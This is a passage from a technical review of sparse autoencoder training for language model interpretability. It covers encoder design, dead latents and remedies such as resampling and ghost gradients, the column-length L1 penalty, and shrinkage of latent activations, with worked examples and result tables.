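| 2d₁ | (1.8, 1.0), 1.92 | (1.8, 0), 0.76 | (1.8, 0), 0.76 |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1.4, 1.4), 1.63 | (0.8, 0.8), 0.77 | (0.875, 0.875), 0.75 |

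When only one feature is active, the separate encoder matches the lasso exactly, which no single bias could achieve with tied weights. When both features are active, it shrinks the latents slightly too much.

Bricken and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their trained autoencoders. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, three respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. One fires mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and the third on strings that would decode to ordinary text. The three have similar dictionary columns and similar encoder rows, but the encoder rows tilt away from one another, which helps to distinguish the latents.

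Tilting the rows only part of the way limits how much they amplify interference from the rest of the dictionary. The fully tilted row w₁ has a length of 1.25. For two columns with cosine c, this length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 when c is 0.9 and 7.1 when c is 0.99. Fully separating two nearly parallel features would therefore make both latents much more sensitive to everything else.

A separate encoder also cannot remove all interference from an overcomplete dictionary. The matrix W_e W_d contains the product of every encoder row with every dictionary column. If each latent measures its own feature correctly, the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to m. The matrix has rank at most n, so the square of its diagonal sum is at most n times the sum of its squared entries. The squared entries must therefore add up to at least m²/n. For m = 4,096 latents and n = 512 dimensions, the root mean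 square of the off-diagonal entries is at least 0.041. Random directions with tied weights already give 0.044, so a separate encoder can hardly lower this value. It can, however, move interference from pairs of features where it is harmful to pairs where it matters less, such as features that rarely appear at the same strength or whose interference falls below the encoder's threshold.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained similar autoencoders on the MLP of an open one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, he reports a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its dictionary column. He explains that the column should point along the feature, while the row should point in whatever direction detects the feature with the least interference. In the two-column example, the cosine between w₁ and d₁ is 0.8,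 and a single neighbouring column would need a cosine of 0.87 with d₁ to lower it to 0.5. Many weaker overlaps could have the same effect.

A low cosine alone does not show that the difference is useful. The gradient for an encoder row is always a combination of the inputs, so any part of the row in a direction where the inputs never vary keeps its random initial value. This part lowers the cosine without affecting the latent. Direct comparisons suggest that the benefit of a separate encoder depends on the activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights reduced performance somewhat on MLP layers but not on the residual stream.

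The separate matrix also nearly doubles the number of weights. Bricken and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents as neurons, on a layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, half of them in the encoder.

### Interpretability and loss recovered

Of the dictionary's 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their tests.

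"Towards Monosemanticity" examined four latents closely, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, partly because a simple calculation can identify such text. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of tokens in the training data, but for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired. This share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its value was above 5. The latent missed some Arabic text, including the prefix that means "the", but another latent fired on that prefix. No single neuron played the same role. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

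To test more typical latents, one author rated 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each sample covered one part of the range from weak to strong activity, because many polysemantic neurons look consistent if one checks only their strongest examples. The score, out of 14, combined the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the text and the predicted next tokens. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The difference is very large, though it rests on one person's judgement of a small sample.

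The explanations fitted a latent's weak activations less well than its strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some dictionary columns may point slightly away from the feature they should represent, which would let other features weakly activate the latent too.

They also had the language model Claude write an explanation for each latent or neuron and then use it to predict activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons, although latents from a transformer with shuffled weights had an even higher median score. In a second test, Claude used the explanations to judge which next tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

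The latents were also more consistent across training runs than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and a dictionary for it. They matched each latent with the latent in the other dictionary that had the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. In his replication, Nanda also found that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable. About 92% of his dictionary columns were spread over more than ten neurons, so most latents were not copies of individual neurons.

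The 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain will probably require more latents than the last. They kept finding new and rarer latents when they trained larger dictionaries, which suggests that even this small model had more features than they had found.

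## February 2024: why some latents stop firing

A larger dictionary helps only if its latents fire. About 11% of the 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied never or almost never fired. In their widest autoencoders, most latents almost never fired. This made the method hard to scale up, and in February 2024 Anthropic published an explanation.

### How a latent dies

Let z be a latent's value before the ReLU. On an input where the latent fires, the slope of the loss with respect to z is

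λ − 2dᵢ · (x − x̂)

The first term comes from the L1 penalty and always pushes z down. The second comes from the reconstruction error and pushes z up if the latent's column points towards the part of x that the reconstruction is missing. Training therefore raises z only if dᵢ · (x − x̂) is greater than λ/2. When z is negative, the latent is zero and a small change in z does not affect the loss, so the encoder row, the encoder bias and the dictionary column all have a gradient of zero. If z is negative on every input, the latent never gets a gradient and is dead.

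New latents are especially likely to stop firing because their columns start random. Suppose λ is 1 and the missing part of x has length 2 in 512 dimensions. A column needs a cosine of 0.25 with the missing part to offset the penalty, but a random column typically has a cosine of about ±0.044. Almost every time a new latent fires, training therefore makes it less likely to fire again. Each firing also turns the column slightly towards the missing part of x, so the latent survives if its column becomes useful before z falls below zero on every input.

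According to Bricken and colleagues, a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and long training all seem to produce more dead latents. The Pythia results with λ = 0 showed that the L1 penalty is not the only cause.

Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to data with a large mean. If the mean is γ times as long as the typical deviation from it, the share of random latents that cannot fire on any of 100,000 inputs is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations. In the earlier example with a mean of length 10, γ is 2.2, giving a share of about 3%. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, γ is about 15, giving a share of 39%. The problem seems less serious for language models.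 Simon and colleagues could avoid dead latents on every language model they tested, though they mostly trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents.

Simon and colleagues also found that a dead latent can return if the autoencoder has a pre-bias. All latents share the pre-bias, so when the live latents' errors change it, z changes for the dead ones too. On artificial data, latents with negative z on every input revived as the pre-bias approached the mean, and stayed dead when the pre-bias was frozen. Recovery was very slow when the mean was large. With γ at 30 or more, the pre-bias had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps. Starting the pre-bias at the centre of the data, as Bricken and colleagues did, avoids this delay.

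### Latents that almost never fire

Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is non-zero, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two peaks. In one dictionary, the main peak was around one token in 100,000, and a second was around one in ten million. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none in the other group, which they called the ultralow-density cluster.

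The two groups overlapped in large dictionaries with a high λ. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by combining density with the encoder bias and the dot product of each latent's encoder row and dictionary column. More latents in the cluster stopped firing with longer training, which suggests that many of them were slowly dying. Bricken and colleagues considered the cluster an artefact of training the autoencoder rather than a property of the language model.

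Neel Nanda found no dead latents in his replication, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder rows of this rare cluster were nearly identical, and on one input 95% of its latents fired together. Their dictionary columns were no more alike than random directions. When he trained another autoencoder from a different random start, the rare latents' encoder rows converged on the same direction. This suggested that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he forced the encoder rows to be perpendicular to it, another cluster formed around a new direction.

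### The pre-bias as an extra threshold

Anthropic found that the latents in the cluster had almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons, which were weakly active across the whole dataset. Most other latents had similar weights on these neurons but also large weights on others.

The proposed explanation has three steps.

1. The latents in the cluster never acquired a useful dictionary column. Whenever one fires, it makes the loss worse, so the gradient lowers z.
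2. This pushes the latent's weights on most neurons towards zero. A latent fires when its weights match the current input, so lowering z means reducing the weights that matched.
3. The weakly active neurons are an exception. After the autoencoder subtracts the pre-bias, each of them has a steady non-zero value. A weight of the opposite sign lowers z on nearly every token, just as a more negative encoder bias would.

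Small steady inputs can have a large combined effect. For example, suppose 50 neurons each have a steady value of −0.1 after the subtraction, and Adam changes every weight by 0.001. Lowering the encoder bias reduces z by 0.001, while raising the 50 weights reduces it by 50 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.005.

This accounts for most of what Nanda saw. The steady values come from the language model and the data, so failed latents get the same encoder direction from any random start. That direction is a real property of the activations, but it is not a feature that the latents represent. Their decoder columns look random because a column only changes when its latent fires. Anthropic says experiments on larger models confirmed some implications of this account, but gives no figures and asks readers to treat the update as informal. It concludes that the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty stops latents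 from firing before they become useful.

### Restarting dead latents

Bricken and colleagues had already tried to give dead latents another chance by resampling them during training:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on a random sample of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to its squared loss, so that a vector with twice the loss of another is four times as likely to be picked.
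4. For each dead latent, draw one vector with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new dictionary column.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights and biases that have changed.

The restarted latent's column points towards something the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so it is useful from the start. The short encoder row keeps the latent's first values small, which limits disruption to the other latents.

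Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It also worked better than restarting latents with random weights. But it caused spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

The test for dead latents also missed most of the ultralow-density cluster. At 8,192 vectors per step, 12,500 steps cover about 102 million, so a latent that fires on one in ten million vectors would fire about ten times in that period and count as alive.

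### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could be dead even with resampling. It proposed ghost gradients, an extra loss term that gives dead latents a gradient.

The autoencoder computes its reconstruction as usual, which leaves a residual x − x̂. It then makes a second pass with only the dead latents, using eᶻ in place of the ReLU. At z = −3, for example, the ReLU's value and slope are both 0, while those of eᶻ are both about 0.05. Anthropic rescales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual and measures the squared error between the two. It scales this error to match the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the loss. Anthropic treats both scale factors as constants when computing gradients.

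Because the output is shorter than the residual, the extra term tends to raise z for dead latents whose columns point towards the residual. It also turns the columns towards the residual. A latent counts as dead after 2 million tokens without firing, a much shorter period than in resampling. A latent with a density of one in ten million has about an 82% chance of not firing for that long, so ghost gradients also reach most of the ultralow-density cluster.

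Anthropic's autoencoders then had very few dead latents, and often none. They performed at least as well as resampled autoencoders with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed, but training a larger autoencoder in which half the latents were dead could take even more.

In February Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so that ghost gradients applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that reviving dead latents was not the only way the method helped. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but early tests on larger models showed little difference. In March Anthropic withdrew its recommendation of ghost gradients because, after bug fixes and other changes to training, they no longer gave a meaningful improvement.

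### Raising λ gradually

By April, fewer than 1% of the latents in Anthropic's autoencoders were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost gradients. One change was to raise λ gradually from zero at the start of training. While λ is zero, the slope for a firing latent is −2dᵢ · (x − x̂). With a random column, this slope is as likely to raise z as to lower it, so the column has time to become useful before the penalty takes effect.

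It is unclear how much of the improvement came from λ, since the other changes included a new form of the penalty and new starting weights.

The figure also depends on the definition of a dead latent, which here is one that has not fired on 10 million samples. A latent that fires on one sample in ten million has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. If under 1% of latents were dead, at most about 3% could have fired at that rate, so the definition was not leaving a large cluster of such latents out of the count.

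The share of dead latents rose at larger scales. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues used much the same method on Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively. The largest dictionary still had the most live latents, at about 12 million. Some of the dead latents may represent features too rare to appear in a sample of 10 million tokens.

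Dead latents also occur in designs without an L1 penalty. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that, like ghost gradients, trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applied it to a TopK autoencoder with 9,216 latents, trained on the outputs of a text-retrieval model, and the share of dead latents fell from 29.4% to 0.4%. But as Simon and colleagues point out, the auxiliary loss gives no gradient to latents whose z is negative, because it keeps the ReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that two newer designs still had many nearly dead latents at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss. These latents fired occasionally, which suggested that training had settled on a poor solution.

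### Overlapping directions and the elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that these remedies treat symptoms. They trace dead latents to the instability of the lasso solution when dictionary columns overlap.

Suppose two columns, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine of 0.98 and λ is 0.4. For the input d₁ + d₂, the lasso solution is (0.90, 0.90). Moving the input by 0.18 in the direction of d₁ − d₂ changes the solution to (1.80, 0), so the latents move about seven times as far as the input. A one-pass encoder needs very large weights to reproduce such large changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the unstable latents below the ReLU's threshold, where they stay.

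Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net, which changes the loss to

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m) + λ₂‖f‖²

The last term is a squared penalty, which makes the best code vary more smoothly with the input. With λ₂ = 0.1, the same two inputs give (0.86, 0.86) and (1.01, 0.71). The second latent now stays active, so the code is more stable but less sparse.

The weights wᵢ set a separate L1 penalty for each latent. Chaudhry and colleagues keep a running average of each latent's value and compare it with the mean for the most active 5% of latents. In the Llama experiment, a latent whose average is a quarter of that mean has a weight of 2, and one whose average is a hundredth of it has the maximum weight of 10. This is meant to suppress spurious latents while reducing shrinkage in useful ones. A large weight could easily make a latent that starts badly stop firing, so all the weights stay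 at 1 early in training and then change gradually.

The theory does not fully explain how the method works in practice. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the squared penalty limits how far the best code can move to 1/(2√λ₂) times the change in the input. In the notation used here, their λ₂ for Llama was 0.0002, which gives a limit of about 35. With the pair of columns whose cosine is 0.98, the code moves only up to 7 times as far as the input, so the guarantee rules out only much more extreme instability. Chaudhry and colleagues also attribute the fuller use of the dictionary to heavier penalties on the most active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest penalties.

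The comparison between the method and a TopK autoencoder used three kinds of data. The artificial data had 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 features active at a time, and the typical cosine similarity between two features was 0.9.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents: TopK | Dead latents: elastic net | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
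| Artificial | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Artificial | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

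The elastic net had fewer dead latents in every test except Pythia at an L0 of 16, but it explained less variance on both language models. When the artificial features did not overlap, it had no dead latents and explained slightly less variance than the alternatives.

The comparison probably makes TopK look worse than it would in normal use, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without an auxiliary loss. In the artificial test, the large mean of the data could also account for most of the dead latents, without any instability in the lasso. The features all have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, so they share a large common component, which makes the mean about nine times as long as the typical deviation. The encoder does not subtract a pre-bias. Under these conditions, Simon and colleagues' formula, in its version for TopK, predicts that at an L0 of 16 about 95% of latents are dead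 before training begins.

On Llama, 39% to 55% of the elastic net's 131,072 latents were still dead. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that training on about 400 million tokens was too short for very specialised latents to become active. At an L0 of 64, the elastic net had about 72,000 live latents and TopK about 26,000, yet TopK explained much more of the variance. Some of TopK's live latents had nearly identical columns. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether the latents were interpretable, so it is unclear whether the elastic net's extra live latents represent anything useful.

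## April 2024: the column length moves into the penalty

In April 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing the length of the dictionary columns. Its new loss multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of that latent's column:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

Under the old loss, an autoencoder could lower its L1 penalty by lengthening a decoder column by a factor c and dividing the latent's encoder row and bias by c. Under the new loss, the latent still falls to fᵢ/c, but the column's length rises to c‖dᵢ‖, so their product, which the new loss penalizes, doesn't change. The columns can therefore have any length.

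The table shows one latent at three column lengths. The input is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The decoder has no bias, and λ is 0.4.

| Column length | 1 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (12, 16) |
| Encoder row | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Encoder bias | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Latent | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Reconstruction | (1.08, 1.44) | (1.08, 1.44) | (1.08, 1.44) |
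| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Old penalty, λf | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| New penalty, λf‖d‖ | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

### Equivalence to fixed-length columns

The first column of the table is an ordinary autoencoder with a column of length 1, and it has the same output and the same new penalty as the other two. Any autoencoder can be converted in this way. For each latent, multiply the encoder row and the encoder bias by ‖dᵢ‖, and divide the column by ‖dᵢ‖. The value before the ReLU grows by a factor of ‖dᵢ‖, so the new latent is fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Its contribution to the reconstruction is

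(fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)(dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖) = fᵢdᵢ

as before, and its ordinary L1 penalty is λfᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which is what the new loss gave the original.

Every autoencoder under the new loss therefore has a unit-norm counterpart with the same loss. Every unit-norm autoencoder also has the same loss under both versions, because the two penalties are identical when every column has length 1. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for both versions, and their best solutions compute the same reconstructions. The new penalty has the same bias towards small latents as the old one, and any difference in results must come from training.

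*Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) proved this equivalence for dictionary learning, where no encoder restricts the latents' values. Let A be the sum of one latent's values over the whole dataset and c the length of its column. Three penalties have the same minimum: A with c fixed at 1, the product Ac, and ½(A² + c²). Multiplying the latent's values by a factor and dividing its column by the same factor leaves Ac unchanged. This rescaling can set c to 1, where the first penalty equals Ac, or make A and c equal, where the third penalty is smallest and also equals Ac. A penalty on squared column lengths can therefore treat all latents evenly, but only if A is squared too.

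### Folding the lengths into the encoder

Anthropic does the conversion once, after training, so that its analysis code can assume columns of length 1. People who skip this step can misjudge how far an edit moves the activation vector. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares autoencoders from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Every column has length 1 in the Gemma Scope autoencoder it used, while the lengths in the Llama Scope one range from 0.87 to 2.14.

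### Training without the constraint

When the column lengths were fixed, the reconstruction error still pushed the columns to grow, and researchers had to remove that growth at every step. The new penalty counteracts it. At the lasso solution, the error's gradient along an active column is −λfᵢ, which lengthens the column. The gradient of λfᵢ‖dᵢ‖ along the column is λfᵢ, which shortens it by the same amount. The two cancel, so Adam can update the columns like any other weights, without a projection before the update or a length reset after it.

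Column length now affects learning speed instead. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, one Adam step can move a column with 512 entries by about 0.001. Such a step turns a column of length 1 by at most 0.06°, but it can turn a column of length 0.1 by up to 0.6°. Short columns can therefore change direction quickly early in training.

The recommended starting length is between 0.05 and 1, and 0.1 in most cases. Anthropic describes its choice as unprincipled, but a short calculation gives similar values. The columns start in random directions, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and both biases start at zero. About half the latents then fire on any input, and if every column has length ℓ, the first reconstruction is on average

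x̂ ≈ ℓ²(m/2n)x

With 131,072 latents and 512 dimensions, a column length of 0.1 makes the reconstruction 1.28 times as long as the input, which is close to the input's length. A column length of 1 would make it 128 times as long. The same formula explains why, as Anthropic reports, the error at the start of training grows with the number of latents, m. With 4 million latents, a column length of 0.1 makes the reconstruction about 41 times as long as the input. In January 2025 Anthropic changed the starting encoder to n/m times the transpose of the decoder, where n is the number of dimensions, which cancels the growth.

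Starting with the transpose also helps new latents. Each one initially fires only when its column points partly towards the input, so its contribution is in roughly the right direction. Training can change the two matrices independently from the first step.

### The scale of the activations

A given λ is hard to interpret unless the size of the activations is known, because λ has to grow in proportion to them. *normalizing sparse autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the resulting inconsistency between layers a flaw in the original method. Without a correction, L0 correlated with the size of a layer's activations, and normalising the activations weakened this correlation considerably.

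Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of an activation vector is √n. It wanted the same λ to have the same effect for transformers of different sizes. The choice of √n makes sense because a vector of that length typically has a dot product of about ±1 with a random unit vector, whatever n is. At the default λ of 5, the soft threshold is 2.5, about two and a half times the size of a typical random dot product in both narrow and wide models. If the average length were 1, the typical size would be 1/√n and the equivalent λ would be 5/√n, which is 0.22 for 512 dimensions and 0.08 for 3,584.

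The scaling is also easy to undo after training. If an autoencoder was trained on activations multiplied by s, dividing both of its biases by s and leaving its matrices unchanged makes it work on the original activations. Its latents and reconstructions then shrink by a factor of s. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a similar step that also incorporates the mean of the data.

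### Results on small models

Anthropic published results for a one-layer and a four-layer transformer. Each autoencoder had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 activation vectors, or about 820 million vectors in total. Bricken and colleagues had used ten times as many vectors.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
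| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 100 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 39 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
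| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Even after the data is scaled, λ is only roughly comparable, since the highest L0 at each value of λ is two to three times the lowest. The percentages in the last column are not fully comparable either, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, while zeroing an MLP layer removes only that layer's contribution. Recovering 90% of the loss on the residual stream can therefore leave a larger increase in prediction loss than recovering 90% on an MLP layer.

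Anthropic believed the change to the columns and the penalty was its most important since "Towards Monosemanticity". When m was large, the old method often gave a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. With the new method, the loss fell consistently as m grew, up to several million latents.

The table does not isolate the effect of the new penalty, because it contains no runs with the old one and Anthropic did not ablate every other change it made at the same time. Anthropic generally adopted a change if the loss fell by at least 1% across many settings, or if the loss stayed about the same and the method became simpler. It acknowledges that a low loss was not its ultimate goal, but it preferred the loss to L0 because L0 was unstable. In one case, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0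 by 30%.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

A month later, Templeton and colleagues used the new loss to train dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, with λ = 5 and almost the same scaling.

Runs of this size needed too much compute to tune by trial and error, so the researchers first measured how the loss depended on compute. The compute for a run is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to choose the length of the largest run. Losses can only be compared at a fixed λ, because changing λ changes what the loss measures. They found that dictionaries with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to be interpretable, but had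 little confidence that this loss was the best measure.

Some latents responded to quite abstract properties. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a typo in English prose. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Holding this latent at ten times its highest observed value made the model describe itself as the bridge.

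These are selected examples, but the researchers also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for both and used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. For 82% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so these latents were not copies of earlier neurons.

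The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept's chance of having its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training data. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can specify it together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State can together specify New York City.

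### DeepMind's test of the penalty

The most direct comparison of the two penalties is in *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). They call the new penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1, and tested it on gated autoencoders, whose encoders determine separately which latents fire and how large their values are. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B, at three depths.

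One version used the ordinary L1 penalty, columns of length 1 and resampling of dead latents. The other used RI-L1 with columns that started at length 0.1, and no resampling. At the same L0, the two preserved the model's predictions about equally well. But around 40% of the first version's latents were dead at the middle depth despite resampling, while the second version avoided dead latents without it.

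The similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy and the easier training are both what one would expect from the equivalence. The comparison is better controlled than Anthropic's, because in both versions the encoder started as the decoder's transpose and λ increased gradually. It still doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to Anthropic's results, since those autoencoders had no gates.

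The two versions also differed in one part of the gated loss. Gated autoencoders have an extra reconstruction term that trains the part of the encoder that selects latents. Originally this term used a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error did not affect the columns. In June 2024 Anthropic tried the new penalty with the frozen copy, and the columns kept shrinking while the scale of the latent values kept growing. This was probably because the penalty multiplies column length by the selecting part's values, while the main reconstruction uses separately scaled values. Training could lower the penalty without changing the main reconstruction by shortening a column and raising that separate scale. The extra term would have opposed this if its gradient had reached the columns. Both Anthropic and DeepMind unfroze the decoder in this term.

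### Use after 2024

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU and the L1 penalty with a function that levels off for large latents, but that function still takes fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the latent's value times its column length, as its input. The open-source library documented in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* also multiplies each latent's value by its column length by default, but it does so before the activation function and divides the length out afterwards. This makes no difference with a ReLU, but it can change which latents TopK keeps. For example, if two latents have values of 3 and 2 and columns of length 1 and 2, their contributions have lengths 3 and 4. An encoder that keeps only the largest value would keep the first latent without the adjustment and the second with it.

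Columns of length 1 also remain common. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* lists them among SAEBench's defaults, although *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies SAEBench's standard ReLU baseline as Anthropic's April 2024 design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* removes the part of each column's gradient that is parallel to the column and resets the column's length to 1, much as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023.

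## 2024 to 2026: activations that come out too small, and the methods that replaced L1

Letting the columns have any length made training easier but did not change the size of the latents. Under either form of the L1 penalty, an active latent comes out smaller than the feature it measures. This is called shrinkage, or feature suppression, and most designs proposed from 2024 onwards were meant to remove it.

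Suppose one latent, with a column of length 1, has to rebuild the number 2, and λ is 1.

| Latent | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss is lowest at an activation of 1.5, which is λ/2 too small, as the soft-threshold rule predicts. The shortfall is the same at every strength, so a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its value, while one of strength 1 loses half.

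Overlap between columns changes this amount. If two equally strong features are active and their columns have a cosine of c, the lasso reduces each activation by λ/(2(1 + c)). With λ = 1, that is 0.31 when the cosine is 0.6 and 1.25 when it is −0.6. Adding λ/2 back to every active latent would therefore not exactly correct the shrinkage in a real dictionary, where columns overlap.

### A repair after training

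Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in February 2024, using autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Their λ was equivalent to about 1 in this report's notation, so when a latent fires alone, its activation should be about 0.5 too small. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activation vectors, and in the last layer 99.5%.

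Their remedy was a second round of training without the penalty. They gave each latent a scale factor between the encoder and the decoder, and froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire on the same inputs. When they let the encoder train as well, many more latents fired, because no penalty kept them at zero. The table shows the improvement averaged across the six layers. The last column is the share of the increase in the language model's perplexity that the extra training undid.

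| What the second round trained | Fall in squared error | Perplexity damage undone |
|---|---|---|
| The original autoencoder, penalty included | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, decoder bias and dictionary columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The corrections in layer 5 were roughly consistent with a constant shortfall. Their size had almost no correlation with a latent's average strength (−0.08), although the correlation was 0.38 with firing frequency held fixed. However, latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, which Wright and Sharkey had not predicted. The improvement in the last layer is also hard to explain by shrinkage alone. Its reconstructions were already about the right length, yet its squared error fell by 12%, more than in any other layer. Some of that improvement probably came from better column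 directions.

Length is an imperfect measure of shrinkage in any case. If x is (2, 1) and the reconstruction is (2, 0), the reconstruction is 11% too short, but the part it does capture has the right size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore used a different measure:

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ · x)

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling can achieve. In the example just given, γ is 4/4 = 1, so there is no shrinkage. For the latent that rebuilds 2 as 1.5, γ is 2.25/3 = 0.75. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was below 1 for autoencoders with an L1 penalty and fell further as λ rose.

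### The tanh penalty

The same month, Anthropic reported an attempt to prevent shrinkage during training. It replaced each latent's L1 penalty with

(A/B) tanh(B fᵢ)

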